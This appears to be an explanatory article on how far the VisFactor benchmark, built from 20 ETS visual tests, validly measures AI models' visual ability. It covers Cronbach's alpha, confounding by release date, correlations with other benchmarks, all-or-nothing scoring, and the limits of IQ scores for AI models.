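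VisFactor, the benchmark based on 20 of ETS's tests, has the most detailed evidence on how models' scores on different visual tests go together. Yuan and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94, which they describe as excellent. Alpha measures how consistently a set of tests ranks the test-takers. If the scores on each test are equally spread out, it depends only on the number of tests, k, and their average correlation, r:

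alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With 20 tests, an average correlation of 0.45 between tests gives an alpha of 0.94, and even 0.3 gives 0.90. So a high alpha means that VisFactor's total score ranks these models consistently, but it doesn't show that the 20 tests measure one ability.

The test-takers were 39 models and one entry for the students' average. Eight developers made the 39 models, and OpenAI and Alibaba together made 18 of them. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, and a new version usually builds on the last, so the models are much less independent than 39 unrelated people would be.

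Progress over time also makes unrelated skills appear connected. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, newer models are better at most things because developers work on many skills at once. If matrix scores and scores on a robot task each correlate at 0.8 with a model's release date and have no other connection, they will still correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. VisFactor's overall scores somewhat follow release dates. They stayed around 25% for most of 2025, then rose above 40% with Gemini 3.0 and several later models.

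Yuan and colleagues tried to remove this general improvement by subtracting each model's average from its scores. They had grouped the 20 tests into ten factors, such as visualization and visual memory:

| Average correlation | Original scores | After subtracting each model's average |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the same factor | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Tests of different factors | 0.49 | −0.06 |

Most of the agreement between different kinds of test disappeared. This is weaker evidence against a single ability than it looks, because the subtraction itself forces some scores up and others down. With 20 equally variable tests, it makes the average correlation about −0.05 whatever the tests measure. The 0.23 is more informative, because it suggests that tests of the same factor share something beyond how good the model is overall. Repeating the analysis on models of about the same age from different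 developers would be useful, though there may be too few of them.

### Comparing VisFactor with other benchmarks

If VisFactor measures visual ability, its scores should agree with those on other visual tests. Yuan and colleagues compared it with 13 benchmarks, including these:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with VisFactor |
|---|---|---|
| VisualPuzzles | visual reasoning | 0.93 |
| MMMU-Pro | questions about images in many subjects | 0.81 |
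| VisualSphinx | generated visual puzzles | 0.23 |
| GamiBench | origami folding | 0.22 |
| OCRBench-v2 | reading text in images | 0.02 |
| MathVista | mathematics with images | −0.49 |

The researchers take the high correlations as evidence that VisFactor measures visual intelligence, and the low ones as evidence that it measures something the other benchmarks don't. Either result counts in VisFactor's favor, so the test is too easy to pass. VisFactor includes paper folding, so one might expect its scores to correlate strongly with scores on an origami benchmark, and the correlation of 0.22 could equally count as evidence against VisFactor. The comparison would be more convincing if the researchers had predicted beforehand which correlations would be high.

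Some of the correlations are also based on few models, because the other benchmarks' papers had not tested many of the same ones. With six models, two unrelated tests will produce a correlation of 0.81 or stronger, positive or negative, about one time in 20. Yuan and colleagues also calculated nearly 400 correlations, for each factor and each of the 20 tests, so some will be high by chance.

### When the same score means something different

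A person and a model can get the same score in different ways. Yuan and colleagues expect a person taking VisFactor's test of recognising identical pictures either to solve nearly all of it or to fail completely, but most models scored between 30% and 60%. They see this "middle score anomaly" as evidence that the models lack genuine reasoning.

The scoring may explain much of it. A model gets credit for an item only if it answers all five yes-or-no questions about it correctly. If its mistakes are independent, a model that gets 85% of the single questions right will score about 44% (0.85⁵). So the models in this range may have been right on about 79% to 90% of the single questions. The students still did much better under the same rule.

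Psychologists have a standard way to check whether a test works the same way for two groups, called differential item functioning analysis. They compare members of the two groups who have the same total score and look for items that one group gets right more often. Mensa Norway's test would suit a simple version of this, because its puzzles get harder but are all worth one point. A person who gets 20 of the 35 right will probably have solved most of the early puzzles and few of the late ones. A model might get the same score, and so the same IQ, by solving some of the last puzzles but missing several early ones because of small details. Its IQ then wouldn't mean the same thing as the person's.

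### Keeping the tests without the IQ

Some people conclude that human intelligence tests shouldn't be used on AI. *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the record score but cautions that IQ tests were never made for large models. ETtoday adds that such a score leaves out factual accuracy, tool use and long-term planning. A person's IQ score leaves these out too, so the objection is strong only if a model's score also fails to predict them. We shouldn't assume that it does predict them.

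However, giving up human tests wouldn't solve the validity problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes growing questions about the reliability of AI benchmarks in general. A single score can also mislead even when it isn't based on human norms. On the research group Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. But Lee points out in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the order is reversed for software engineering alone, with 164 for Astra and 167 for Fable.

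Yuan and colleagues use human tests more modestly. They chose ETS's kit because it gives a profile of narrow abilities rather than an overall IQ. A folding test can show that a model stops tracking the paper correctly after three folds, which is useful to a developer even if it predicts nothing else. It can also support a direct comparison with people, without an IQ scale, provided that both get the same items and scoring. On VisFactor's tests, for example, the students did better than GPT-5.5.
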